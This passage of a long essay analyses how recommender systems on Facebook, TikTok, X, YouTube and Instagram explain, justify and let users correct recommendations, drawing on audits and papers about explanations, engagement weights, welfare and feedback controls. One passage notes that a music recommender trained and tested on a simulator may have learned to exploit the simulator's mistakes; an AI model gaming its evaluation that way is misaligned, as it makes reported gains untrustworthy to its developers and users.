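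Facebook's explanations showed only one attribute and favoured those that many people share. A dishonest advertiser could therefore keep a sensitive criterion out of the explanation by adding a common one. The explanations also listed location as a possible reason when the researchers hadn't specified any location. When an attribute came from the data broker Acxiom, users learned the broker's name but not whether the attribute concerned, say, their income or their home.

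According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers by reviewing advertisements before they run. Even if the review works perfectly, people who see an honest advertisement still get an incomplete explanation.

TikTok gives reasons for recommending individual videos. *WhichTok?* (2026) lists eight, such as that the user liked or commented on similar videos, follows the account, or lives in a country where the video is popular. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, compared these reasons with the behaviour of automated accounts they controlled. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to one account with "You commented on similar videos", although that account had never commented on anything. Some generic reasons, such as popularity in the country, appeared in every explanation.

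Mousavi and colleagues showed, without access to TikTok's software, that the reason was false. But their result doesn't show how often ordinary users get false reasons, or whether TikTok still gives them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of the platform and found that their results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date, so the 34% figure may be wrong today.

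The way Facebook targets advertisements has changed since 2018, and Meta now offers advertisers AI tools that choose who sees an advertisement. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 Facebook advertisements from 201 participants and picked out those for something local, such as an event or a health service in one town. They expected Facebook's explanations of why people saw these advertisements to mention the place or something the person had done. For 67% of the local advertisements, the only reasons given were generic, such as being over 18 and living in the United States.

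Castleman and Korolova suspect that AI targeting is the cause, though they couldn't tell which advertisers had used it. Their suspicion is plausible, because an explanation that lists an advertiser's choices will contain little if the advertiser left those choices to Meta.

*Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 labels, explanations and controls on six large platforms. These often helped users understand that a platform had made a decision but gave them limited means to verify or contest it, especially for recommendations. The study examined only what appears on the screen, so it can't establish whether the explanations are true.

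### Why a plausible reason may not be the real one

"You watched similar videos" might be true of hundreds of candidate videos that the app didn't show the woman. A fact explains her recommendation only if she would have seen something else without it. An engineer can test this by deleting the fact and rerunning the ranking.

Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, automate the test by searching for a small change to a user's history that would push an item out of the top five or ten. A simpler version only requires the item's score to fall to what the last item on the list scored before the change. In about 30% of cases, the simpler version's explanation failed because the item stayed on the list.

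This can happen because deleting something from a person's history also changes the scores of other items. If the video of the dog's last day were deleted from her log, a sad song's score might fall from 3.4 to 2.9. But if the runner-up also fell, from 3.1 to 2.6, the song would still come first. Attributing the recommendation to the dog video would be plausible, and the video would have raised the song's score, but it wouldn't be why she saw the song.

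An engineer can also miss a real cause by deleting one thing at a time. If the woman has watched ten sad videos and any eight would have been enough to produce the same result, deleting any one of them changes nothing. The engineer has to remove at least three together to see their effect.

People outside the company can't rerun the ranking, but they can compare its results for different users. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool that lets people test their own theories about online advertisements. A language model invents several people who differ mainly in one respect, such as age, and gives each a schedule and a browsing history. The tool visits websites posing as each person, collects the advertisements, and uses a language model to judge which age group each advertisement is aimed at.

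Fifteen people were able to use the tool to test their theories. Experts who reviewed the invented people found them credible but noticed some stereotyping. That could distort the results. If the language model gave every older person a history full of gardening websites, the effect of gardening might look like the effect of age.

The woman could use the same idea by opening pairs of new accounts and playing the same sad videos on each, at noon on one and at 1 a.m. on the other. A consistent difference between their feeds would suggest that the time of viewing matters. It wouldn't show what the system has inferred about her, because neither account has her history.

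### Grounds for overturning an inference

Suppose the company admits that its software classed her as low because it put the probability above a threshold of 0.6. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which she might show that something went wrong. In her case, they would be:

| Level, from strongest to weakest | What she would have to show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She was not low |
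| Epistemic contestability | Correct data about her did not justify a probability above 0.6 |
| Somewhere contestability | The software would put someone with similar data in the wrong class |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The probability would be wrong for someone with similar data |

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three popular explanation methods reach only the two weakest levels, even if users' intuitions about what the model should do are correct. One method is the counterfactual explanation, such as "If you had watched one fewer sad video, we would not have classed you as low." A user might reply that one video can't matter so much and that both cases deserve the same answer. If she is right, the software has made a mistake in one of the two cases, but it may not be hers. Perhaps someone who watched one fewer video should also be classed as low.

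Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for cases close to hers. It might show that watching more comedy raises the estimated probability of low mood. If the probability should fall instead, the model's estimate is wrong for at least some of those cases. Its estimate for her may still be right, and the error may be too small to move anyone across the threshold.

Anchors are conditions that nearly always lead the model to the same answer, such as "watched three sad videos after midnight". If an anchor conflicts with a rule of thumb that a user has good reason to trust, the model must be wrong about some similar cases, though not necessarily about hers.

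Most models make mistakes somewhere, so none of these findings is enough to reverse a decision. They could still help her get a review started, which requires less evidence.

Disagreement between equally good models is one stronger ground. Engineers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as its random starting point, and other choices would have produced different models of about the same quality. Suppose the company trains 100 of these, and 65 class her as low while 35 don't. Whichever answer is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her. If the company has no reason to prefer its own model to the others, the chance that its model is wrong about her is at least about 35%.

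Training 100 copies of a platform's main recommender would be extremely expensive, but a separate model that estimates mood could be much smaller. MeloTune's network, for example, has fewer than 95,000 parameters. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because all 100 would make the same mistake if they learned from a log that wrongly recorded a user as having watched one video for forty minutes.

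To contest that mistake, she has to argue instead that the data are wrong. If she shows that she was asleep, the company can remove the entry and run the model again. If the probability falls below 0.6, the inference fails by the company's own standard. This argument assumes that the model is reliable, which a company that uses it cannot credibly deny. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people try a limited number of alternative inputs, so she could find out whether the entry mattered before complaining.

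The remaining ground is evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce early drafts of the essay. Likewise, the woman could explain that her sister is getting divorced and she was looking for advice, or produce a diary entry from that night saying she felt fine. This kind of evidence comes closest to settling whether she was low, but it makes more work for her because she has to persuade the company that the new fact should change its estimate.

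These arguments all hold the company to its own standards, so they work best when both sides want the right answer. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that the two sides' interests conflict in many real settings. If the video app's software predicts only the woman's viewing and doesn't estimate her mood, she has no estimate of her mood to overturn. She can still correct the log, but her main complaint is then about the company's aim.

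### The privacy objection

A platform could argue that it protects people by not putting their moods into words. A partner who picks up the woman's phone, or a hacker, would learn little from an unlabelled embedding but a great deal from "Low mood on 14 nights this month". The company might have to create a new sensitive record to answer her question.

The MeloTune app keeps its memory of the listener on the phone and sends out no listening history, but it can share its estimate of the listener's current mood with people who have agreed to listen together. Its messaging system guarantees delivery of the mood even if the receiving software rejects the rest of the message. The readable part of the estimate is the easiest to pass on, and the numbers behind it stay private.

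An unnamed inference can still be harmful, since a feed can respond to low mood without a label for it. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people with particular health conditions described feeling helpless when related advertisements kept appearing, even though nobody had shown them a profile.

The company can make telling her less risky. It could work out the answer only when she asks, show it after she confirms her identity, and then delete it. People who would rather not know would not have to see it. The company could also describe what she did instead of diagnosing her. "You often finish sad videos after midnight" gives her something to check and reveals less than "depressed". Quartz reported that people would rather be told they were loyal to a brand than be shown their exact purchases, though they still wanted specific explanations.

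An explanation can expose other people too. If the company showed her a real user with a similar history who got a different feed, she might learn something private about that user. Freiesleben and colleagues mention this risk, which is one reason to use an artificial comparison.

If an inference is too sensitive to show the person it describes, the company should have to explain why it is safe to use at all. In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a similar requirement, a "right to reasonable inferences", under which companies would have to justify hard-to-verify inferences that are invasive or damaging. A company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to its purpose, and that the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

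This right would let the woman raise an objection that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. An estimate that she is feeling low could be accurate and still unreasonable to use. She might welcome it in an app she had asked to help her sleep, but object to a video feed using it to keep her watching.

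## Objective: what a recommendation is chosen to achieve

If the woman objects to a feed that uses her low mood to keep her watching, she is objecting to the feed's purpose. The company could answer by naming its public goal, the metric its managers use to track that goal, the loss it trains its models to reduce, or the rule that orders the videos. These can conflict, so naming only one may mislead her.

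### From a goal to a score

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed shows how a public goal, a metric, a loss and a scoring rule differ. The public goal was to bring people closer together, and in *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) promised to favour posts that start conversations. The metric was "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a points system for comments, reactions and shares. A loss measures a model's errors, and training reduces it. A model that predicts comments has a low loss if it correctly predicts who will comment, regardless of what they write. The scoring rule then uses the predictions to rank posts.

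A recommender can improve its metric and still miss much of the goal behind it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes a BuzzFeed post about things white people say. The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. A model could have predicted every comment correctly, and the metric would have gone up, without anyone feeling closer to anyone else.

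The order depends on the weights by which the scoring rule multiplies the predicted probabilities, as in the sum for the sad video. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of liking item A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For item B, the chances are 4% and 3%.

| Weight of a like | Weight of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 1 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Tie |
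| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |

The predictions are the same in every row. Better models could predict the likelihood of a reply more accurately, but people would still have to decide whether a reply should count twice or ten times as much as a like, and they can be asked for their reasons.

According to CNN Business, Facebook built the first version of its MSI ranking in just over a month, and someone at the company asked in an internal note how rigorous research could determine in so little time how much a like should count relative to a comment. A spokeswoman said that a good deal of research had gone into MSI and that Facebook had tested several versions before launch.

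### Weights that Facebook and X have used

In the version that Hagey and Horwitz describe, a like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The "angry" emoji also earned five points because, according to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook took any emoji reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would suggest.

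X, then still Twitter, published its weights in 2023. This was the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The main values come from lists by Social Media Today and by Landian News, in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*:

| Predicted reaction (2023) | Weight |
|---|---|
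| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 |
| Opening the conversation and replying or liking | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Reporting the post | −369 |

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. The reply figure is about twice what the later lists imply. X had already updated the file once within days of releasing it, which probably explains the difference.

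Both sets of weights are now out of date, since Facebook keeps adjusting its points and X has rewritten its system. X's 2026 formula counts how long people pause on a post, which matters to someone who watches without pressing anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's article had praised the 2023 formula for apparently leaving this out, because people will stare at things they would never choose to share. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, gives a weight of 0.004 for each second that X expects a person to spend on a post. Taken at face value, an expected minute adds 0.24 to the score, as much as a 48% chance of a like.

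### Whether engagement shows what people want

A platform could defend such weights by saying that people's behaviour shows what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) tested this claim on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for each person and hid them until the survey. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

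Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking had picked, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the ones in date order, by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking switched on. On politics, then, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, though the small overall preference suggests that the ranking didn't simply give people what they didn't want.

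The hostility measure needs careful interpretation because it rose whichever side a tweet attacked. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on what people say they want might be more pleasant but also more one-sided. However, the new feeds drew on a small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side to include. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

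Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a newer study of 715 X users, which compared posts with the users' answers to a questionnaire on 19 basic values. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than other posts. This does not by itself show that the feed is bad, since people may have good reasons to read those who disagree with them. Neither study covered video, or sad content shown in the small hours.

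Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer an explanation for the gap. They give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps and hopes someone will take it away, but the host refills it. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user wants. The platform aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

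While the user still wants to watch, each video is worth v to her on average. Watching it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each video, she wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self may still carry her on to the next one, with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. As long as she uses the app at all, the expected number of videos T and her expected net benefit S are:

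T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she only failed to resist. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten videos and gains 1 from each. If p is 0, she watches ten and gains 10. If the company picks more moreish videos and p rises to 0.8, she watches 14 and gains only 6, because the four extra videos cost her time and give her nothing. If the company had instead found videos that hold her real interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93 with p at 0, it would have seen her watch the same number of videos, 14, but she would have gained 14.

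When p reaches about 0.91, she watches 20 videos and her gain falls to zero. If p rises further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Managers would see sessions get steadily longer until people suddenly quit. The model assumes that users correctly judge how much they will benefit from a visit. Someone who keeps overestimating that benefit could go on using the app even though it leaves her worse off.

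In the model, engagement can indicate how much users benefit. Videos that make people want to keep watching may also be better videos, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge. A company needs data besides session length to find that point, and even a small survey could help.

### Keeping welfare apart from engagement

Biswas and colleagues' requirement C6 would have companies keep engagement and welfare separate from the start. Their definition of engagement covers clicks, time spent and the mood expressed in self-reports, while welfare covers progress towards long-term goals, the stability of a person's course over time, and gains that depend on the system's help. They hold that a system which treats engagement as welfare cannot be aligned with the user's long-term interests. This claim is too strong, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model a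 platform whose videos have no moreishness can serve its users well by maximising engagement. However, such a platform has no way to detect when this stops being true.

Biswas and colleagues also predict that software built around a person's state could improve welfare with a modest, controllable loss of engagement, while ordinary recommenders would have to give up much more. They propose to test this by plotting each kind of system's loss of engagement against its gain in welfare, but they have no results yet.

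Separate measurement does not settle what happens when the measures conflict. By 2020 Facebook had researchers working to reduce false and divisive content, and evidence that the MSI ranking spread it by boosting posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. Facebook had removed this boost for civic and health information, and the team wanted to go further. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company knew about the harm from sources other than engagement, but engagement still took priority. To protect anyone, C6 needs a further rule about which measure takes priority. For example, a video app could reject any change that lengthens night-time sessions if more users regret them the next day.

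Regret is itself only a proxy for welfare. People may regret a night of crying over videos that did them good, and those who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Welfare is also hard to train for, as *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains for chatbots. The outcomes that matter take weeks to appear and produce few, noisy signals, so training drifts towards whatever the company can measure immediately. Using several welfare measures, and keeping some out of training as a check, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

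### A recommender with its objective written down

Chan, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Music Recommendation*, describe a system that does state its objective. It chooses songs for apps run by LUCID, a company whose clinical users are mostly older people, many of them with dementia. Other customers use its music to energise themselves, focus, calm down or sleep. For each candidate song, a simulator trained on listening records predicts four things, and the system combines them:

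Utility = λᵣ · rating + λₑ · engagement + λᵥ · valence + λₐ · arousal

Rating is the chance that the listener will like the song, and engagement is the share of the song that they will play. As in MeloTune, valence is how pleasant the listener's feelings are, and arousal is how activated they feel. Each weight λ can range from −1 to 1. In the version that Chan and colleagues tested, valence and arousal each had a weight of 0.5, and rating and engagement each had a weight of 0.

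Compared with a model that copied LUCID's earlier system, the new one raised predicted valence by 4.0% and arousal by 3.7%, but lowered predicted ratings by 4.2% and engagement by 5.2%. Anyone can see from the formula and these figures what the developers gave up and what they gained, and a listener can find plenty to dispute. No video platform has shown its users this trade-off.

The most obvious thing to contest is the sign of the weight on arousal. In an invented example, a system scores two songs for someone who wants to sleep. The gentle song has a predicted valence of 0.6 and arousal of 0.3, and the lively one has 0.5 and 0.6. The tested weights give the gentle song 0.45 and the lively one 0.55, so the system recommends the lively one. If the weight on arousal were −0.5, the scores would be 0.15 and −0.05, and the system would recommend the gentle one. The formula allows a negative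 weight, but the developers set the weights when they train the system. Chan and colleagues leave it to future work to switch the weights according to what the listener wants.

A listener could also question whether the gains are real, because the system was trained and tested on the same simulator. Chan and colleagues warn that it may partly have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. For people whose data was not used to build it, the simulator accounted for about 43% of the variation in valence and 38% in arousal. Chan and colleagues defend using a simulator on ethical grounds, since a person with dementia may be unable to skip a distressing song or tell anyone about it. That is a good reason to start with simulation, but the benefit to listeners remains unproven until there is a supervised trial.

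Besides the formula, the objective includes a training penalty for straying too far from the earlier system. A listener may therefore hear a song partly because the earlier system would have played it. A version without such a penalty, which always picked the song with the highest prediction, scored better on valence (0.61 against 0.50) but used only about 0.2% of the catalogue. A complete statement of the objective would have to mention the penalty and any later rules that change the order.

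The formula also leaves out anything after listeners report their mood at the end of the session, such as how they sleep or feel the next day. By Biswas and colleagues' definition, a self-reported mood still counts as engagement, so even this system would not meet C6.

### Who decides what is good for her

A company that ranks by welfare has to decide what is good for people, and critics can fairly call this paternalism. Kleinberg and colleagues make such a judgement in their model by favouring the reflective self. The woman may have wanted to cry over a stranger's dog at 1 a.m., and a feed that showed her a breathing exercise instead would be presumptuous and annoying.

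Ranking by watch time also favours one of a person's conflicting wishes over another. It puts what she can't stop watching ahead of what she would choose if asked, without telling her. It is better to let her choose. Anderson and colleagues want chatbot providers to offer an opt-in mode designed for long-term well-being. The provider would state the mode's objective, the chatbot would justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it. A feed could follow the same rules. At noon the woman might ask for fewer sad videos after midnight, and the app could remind her of this at 1 a.m. and let her carry on if she insisted. It isn't paternalism when people set binding limits on their own phone use, as most did in the experiment by Allcott and his colleagues.

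The choice has to be real, though. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, note that placebo controls, which do nothing, can make users more satisfied. They also raise a case that opting in doesn't solve. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research shows that dieting videos harm people with the disorder, and she asks for dieting videos. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, refuse her request.

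There is a case for doing so when the harm is grave and the evidence is strong, but the inference may be wrong, and if the platform hides the videos without telling her, she can't correct it. The platform should tell her that it limits such videos and why, in words that don't amount to a diagnosis, and give her a way to object. The harm from sad videos is less certain and many people find them comforting, so she should choose whether to see them.

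### Two different complaints about a purpose

When a lender refuses a loan, both sides know what would count as a mistake. But nobody can tell whether recommending a sad video was a mistake without knowing what the recommendation was meant to achieve. If the aim was for the woman to be glad the next morning that she had watched it, the recommendation may have been a mistake even though it kept her watching.

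Once a company states its objective, she can complain that a recommendation fails to meet it. The forty minutes she slept through would be one such failure, even for a company that cares only about watch time. Other failures occur when the company's metric doesn't match its goal. In 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that its MSI ranking did not reward content that leads to meaningful interactions. Facebook's own surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. Both complaints were that Facebook was missing its existing goal, and Facebook held most of the evidence. Such complaints fit Freiesleben and colleagues' framework, which holds decision makers to the standards they profess.

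A user can also complain that the objective is wrong, and more accurate predictions don't answer that complaint. The woman can grant that the app predicted her watching perfectly and still say that it should not use her worst nights for that purpose. She needs reasons here more than data, and the company may have reasons too. Stray and colleagues point out that a recommender must be useful to whoever runs it, so she can't expect a business to ignore its income, though she can expect it not to present the pursuit of income as some other goal. Zuckerberg described the 2018 change as a sacrifice that would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and time did fall. But internal documents show that the company was also alarmed that people were commenting and posting less, a motive that someone who knew only the public goal could not have disputed.

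Companies can also phrase an objective so vaguely that no recommendation could fail it, as in "We show you what you'll love." The law makes some platforms publish a list of main parameters, but the list may not say what result the parameters serve. A useful statement names the metric and the largest weights, and says what would count as failure. If a company admits to maximising watch time, users can object to that aim but have little room to argue that the company missed it. They would find it harder to object to a professed concern for their well-being, but easier to show that the company fell short of it.

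A dispute about purpose is in one respect easier to settle on a feed than at a bank, because a feed can rank by different weights for different people, while a bank can't let each applicant decide what makes a good borrower. X already varies the weights between users when it runs experiments. The woman could therefore ask the company to stop counting the time she spends watching after midnight, without asking it to change the rule for anyone else.

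## Correction: whether a user's challenge changes what is served

A company that grants such a request still has to make its software act on it. If the woman presses "Not interested" on a sad video, the app may display a thank-you message and change nothing, or show her fewer such videos only until she next lingers on one. A correction is effective if the system stores it, gives it precedence over later inferences, and serves measurably different videos because of it. She can't easily measure that difference herself, because her feed also changes with what she watches and what other people post.

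### Testing the buttons

The best-known test is *Does this button work?*, which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published in 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension, and Mozilla randomly assigned them to six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. In four of these, the button sent YouTube one of its own commands (dislike, remove from watch history, not interested, or don't recommend channel). In the fifth it sent nothing, and the sixth group had no button. The fifth was a placebo group, which showed what YouTube kept recommending when people's objections never reached it.

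The study drew on 22,722 participants and about 568 million videos. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if research assistants and a machine-learning model classified it as similar to a video the person had already rejected. Even the best command prevented fewer than half of these recommendations. One user had watched a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week and what happened to her bones. The user removed it from their history, but videos about other people's medical mishaps kept appearing for three months.

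According to 9to5Google, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. Avoiding echo chambers is a reasonable aim for political views, but it means the "Not interested" button does less than its name suggests. A person who presses it may be tired of one video, one channel or a whole genre, and the button doesn't let them say which.

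Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same commands with automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then tried a single method of getting rid of the topic up to 40 times. The results were much better for YouTube:

| Command | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
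|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% |

Both sets of figures could be right. The automated accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and never returned to it, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they chose and kept using YouTube, perhaps watching videos similar to those they had rejected. Liu and colleagues' percentages also come from small samples, since they ran only five accounts for each combination of topic and method and recorded ten homepage recommendations from each. None of the commands significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, so they would do little for someone who follows recommendations from one video to the next.

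Removing a video from the watch history is the closest YouTube equivalent to correcting the forty minutes that the woman slept through. In Liu and colleagues' test, accounts whose history was deleted no longer received any recommendations on the alt-right or the political left. But antitheist videos fell only from 32% of recommendations to 24%, which is hardly a change with so few accounts, so deleting a record doesn't guarantee that its influence disappears.

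Kaplan and colleagues tested whether an objection on TikTok still has an effect after later behaviour. They copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, then made the copies behave differently. Among accounts with a history of watching cooking videos, those that kept watching them got 30.5% cooking videos, those that skipped them got 16%, and those that pressed "Not interested" got 4.75%. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that for an account with no history.

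Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching their topic again, in 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 11 runs, accounts that had only skipped the topic got significantly more of it than matching accounts that went on skipping. Among accounts that had pressed "Not interested", this happened in five runs. Bringing a topic back when someone starts watching it again makes sense if they have rediscovered cooking. But the woman is most likely to watch sad videos at the hour when she has asked not to see them, so a button that renewed watching can override would not help her then.

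### A correction that outranks the log

Meta designed *CLEAR*, which it described in October 2026, so that later inferences cannot silently undo a user's correction. The system runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a condensed record of a user's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting". The software then searches the user's history for events that support each interest, such as watching a video about painting, and keeps an inferred interest only if it finds at least three.

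Users can see and edit some of the surviving interests. On Instagram they do this in "Your Algorithm", which started with Reels in the United States in December 2025. By June 2026 it had expanded to Feed, Reels and Explore for English-language users worldwide, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). The system stores a user's additions and removals separately from inferred interests. These edits stay in force until the user changes them, whereas an inferred interest can expire when the evidence for it fades.

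Suppose a user adds "painting". The software checks the entry against Meta's policies and gives it a permanent identifier. It then looks for matching videos using word search, embedding comparisons and a generative model. If the user has already watched videos about painting, it also looks for videos that tend to go with those. The matches join the ordinary candidates, so the edit changes which videos are considered as well as how they rank. The system temporarily boosts the matches in the ranking and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. It also keeps a running count of how much painting the user has seen lately, to prevent the subject from taking over the feed.

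When a user removes an interest, the software drops it from the profile and filters out videos that match it. A newer version also lowers the rank of similar videos that the filter misses.

Meta ran and reported all the tests of this system. In the first, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being personally interested, 29% were passing interests, and 21% were of no interest to them. Users gave other reasons for the remaining 9% or so. The 41% are the same kind of mistake as the one made from Brown's twelve-second stop. Checking for supporting events can't catch such mistakes, because the person did watch the videos and only they can say that their viewing didn't reflect an interest.

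On the day a user declared new interests, an average of 79.6% of those interests brought at least one matching video. This figure counts only people who went on to view more than ten videos, and a single match is an easy standard to meet. Many of the matches would also have appeared without the features that respond to declared interests. Meta tested this by randomly assigning users to versions of Instagram with successive features switched off. With the special search for candidates, the reserved places and the ranking boost all removed, the share of interests that got a match fell by 33.5 percentage points. The search accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved places for 11.1 and the boost for 8.7, though removing them in a different order might have divided the total differently. The experiment used a slightly narrower measure than the 79.6% figure, but together they suggest that roughly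 46% of new interests would have brought a match without any of the three features.

The evidence is thinner for the woman, who wants something to go away. Compared with the filter alone, lowering the rank of similar videos reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared the same day by 11.8%. After 28 days the reduction was 24.0%. These are relative changes, and Meta doesn't give the rate they start from. If half of all removed interests had been reappearing within a day, about 44% would still do so. Meta can show that its newer method works better than the old one, but a user can't tell from these figures how likely a removed interest is to come back.

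Users who had declared at least one interest liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a declared interest and 9.90% of the others, but they spent 10% less time on each matching recommendation and skipped slightly more of them. These figures compare different videos and do not come from an experiment. Even so, a system that ranked purely by watch time would count many of the requested videos as failures, which is a good reason to prevent the ordinary ranking score from overriding users' corrections.

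### What the list of interests leaves out

CLEAR is more lenient than Huang and Grote's triggering standard in one respect. A user can remove "divorce" without showing a serious possibility of error, because the system accepts her edit without review. That is reasonable for a feed, where a mistaken edit mostly affects the person who made it.

CLEAR is much less helpful with the woman's questions. It could partly answer her question about evidence, since the software keeps a set of supporting events for every interest it infers. The paper describes how the software uses these events to filter, sort and find videos, but doesn't describe showing them to anyone. Instagram's announcement doesn't mention such events. It promises an AI-generated summary of topics, and labels such as "From Running" on recommended posts. A user who taps an interest sees examples of videos in that category, according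 to Social Media Today, but these are not necessarily videos the user has watched.

Showing people the supporting events would let them catch more mistakes. Meta had another AI model judge the matches between events and interests, and it classified 77.2% as relevant. The others might look foolish on screen, but users could spot them at a glance. The woman could also point to the video that played while she slept. Currently, she could remove the resulting interest but not dispute the forty minutes of viewing behind it.

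The list also shows only a ranked subset of the interests the system uses, and just 54.4% of events in users' histories matched at least one interest the system had kept. The existing ranking models remain in place and learn from how users respond to what they see. The woman could therefore remove every sad topic and still have an embedding close to those of people who watch sad videos at night.

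Users can't learn from either the paper or the announcement what objective the feed serves or how a video affects them psychologically. The format leaves little room to explain the psychological effect, because describing everything as an interest assumes that videos affect users through their interests. "Keeps watching when low", for example, isn't a topic. Meta also screens both inferred and user-entered interests for sensitivity, so an entry that came close to naming a user's mood might never be shown to her. She could type that she wants less sad content, and that might be all she needs, but she still wouldn't learn whether the system had been responding to her mood.

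### Making the readable profile do the work

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a research design that can use a readable written profile as its main representation of the user, whereas CLEAR places a list of interests alongside existing models. AI models first describe each item from its image, sound or film trailer, without seeing its title. A language model then turns the descriptions of everything a person has chosen into a short summary of their taste. Another model converts this summary into numbers, which an adapted recommender uses to score the catalogue.

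Öncel and colleagues test the design by having a language model edit the profile, either removing every reference to one concept, such as a film genre, or adding a single mention of a new one. If the profile controls the recommendations, items with the removed concept should appear less often and items with the added concept more often. This is a stricter test than asking people whether a profile sounds right, since a system can display an accurate description and ignore it when choosing videos.

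For people with a known history, the system can make its recommendations more accurate by using an unreadable embedding in place of the text, but editing the text then no longer changes the recommendations. The tests also use existing records of film, music and clothing choices and measure the effect of a single edit, so they can't show whether a correction would last through months of new behaviour. CLEAR has stronger evidence on whether edits last, while this design comes closer to guaranteeing that the user is reading what the system acts on. A platform could combine the two by storing edits separately, as CLEAR does, and regularly testing whether changes to the displayed text change the feed.

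### Who would use the controls

For *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), Starke and colleagues surveyed 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2022. The survey covered a blunter kind of challenge, refusing personalisation altogether. When asked which kind of social media feed they would prefer, 37.8% chose one based on what they had watched or read before, 18.1% chose one based on the choices of similar people, and 19.4% chose one without personalisation. The remaining 24.7% didn't know.

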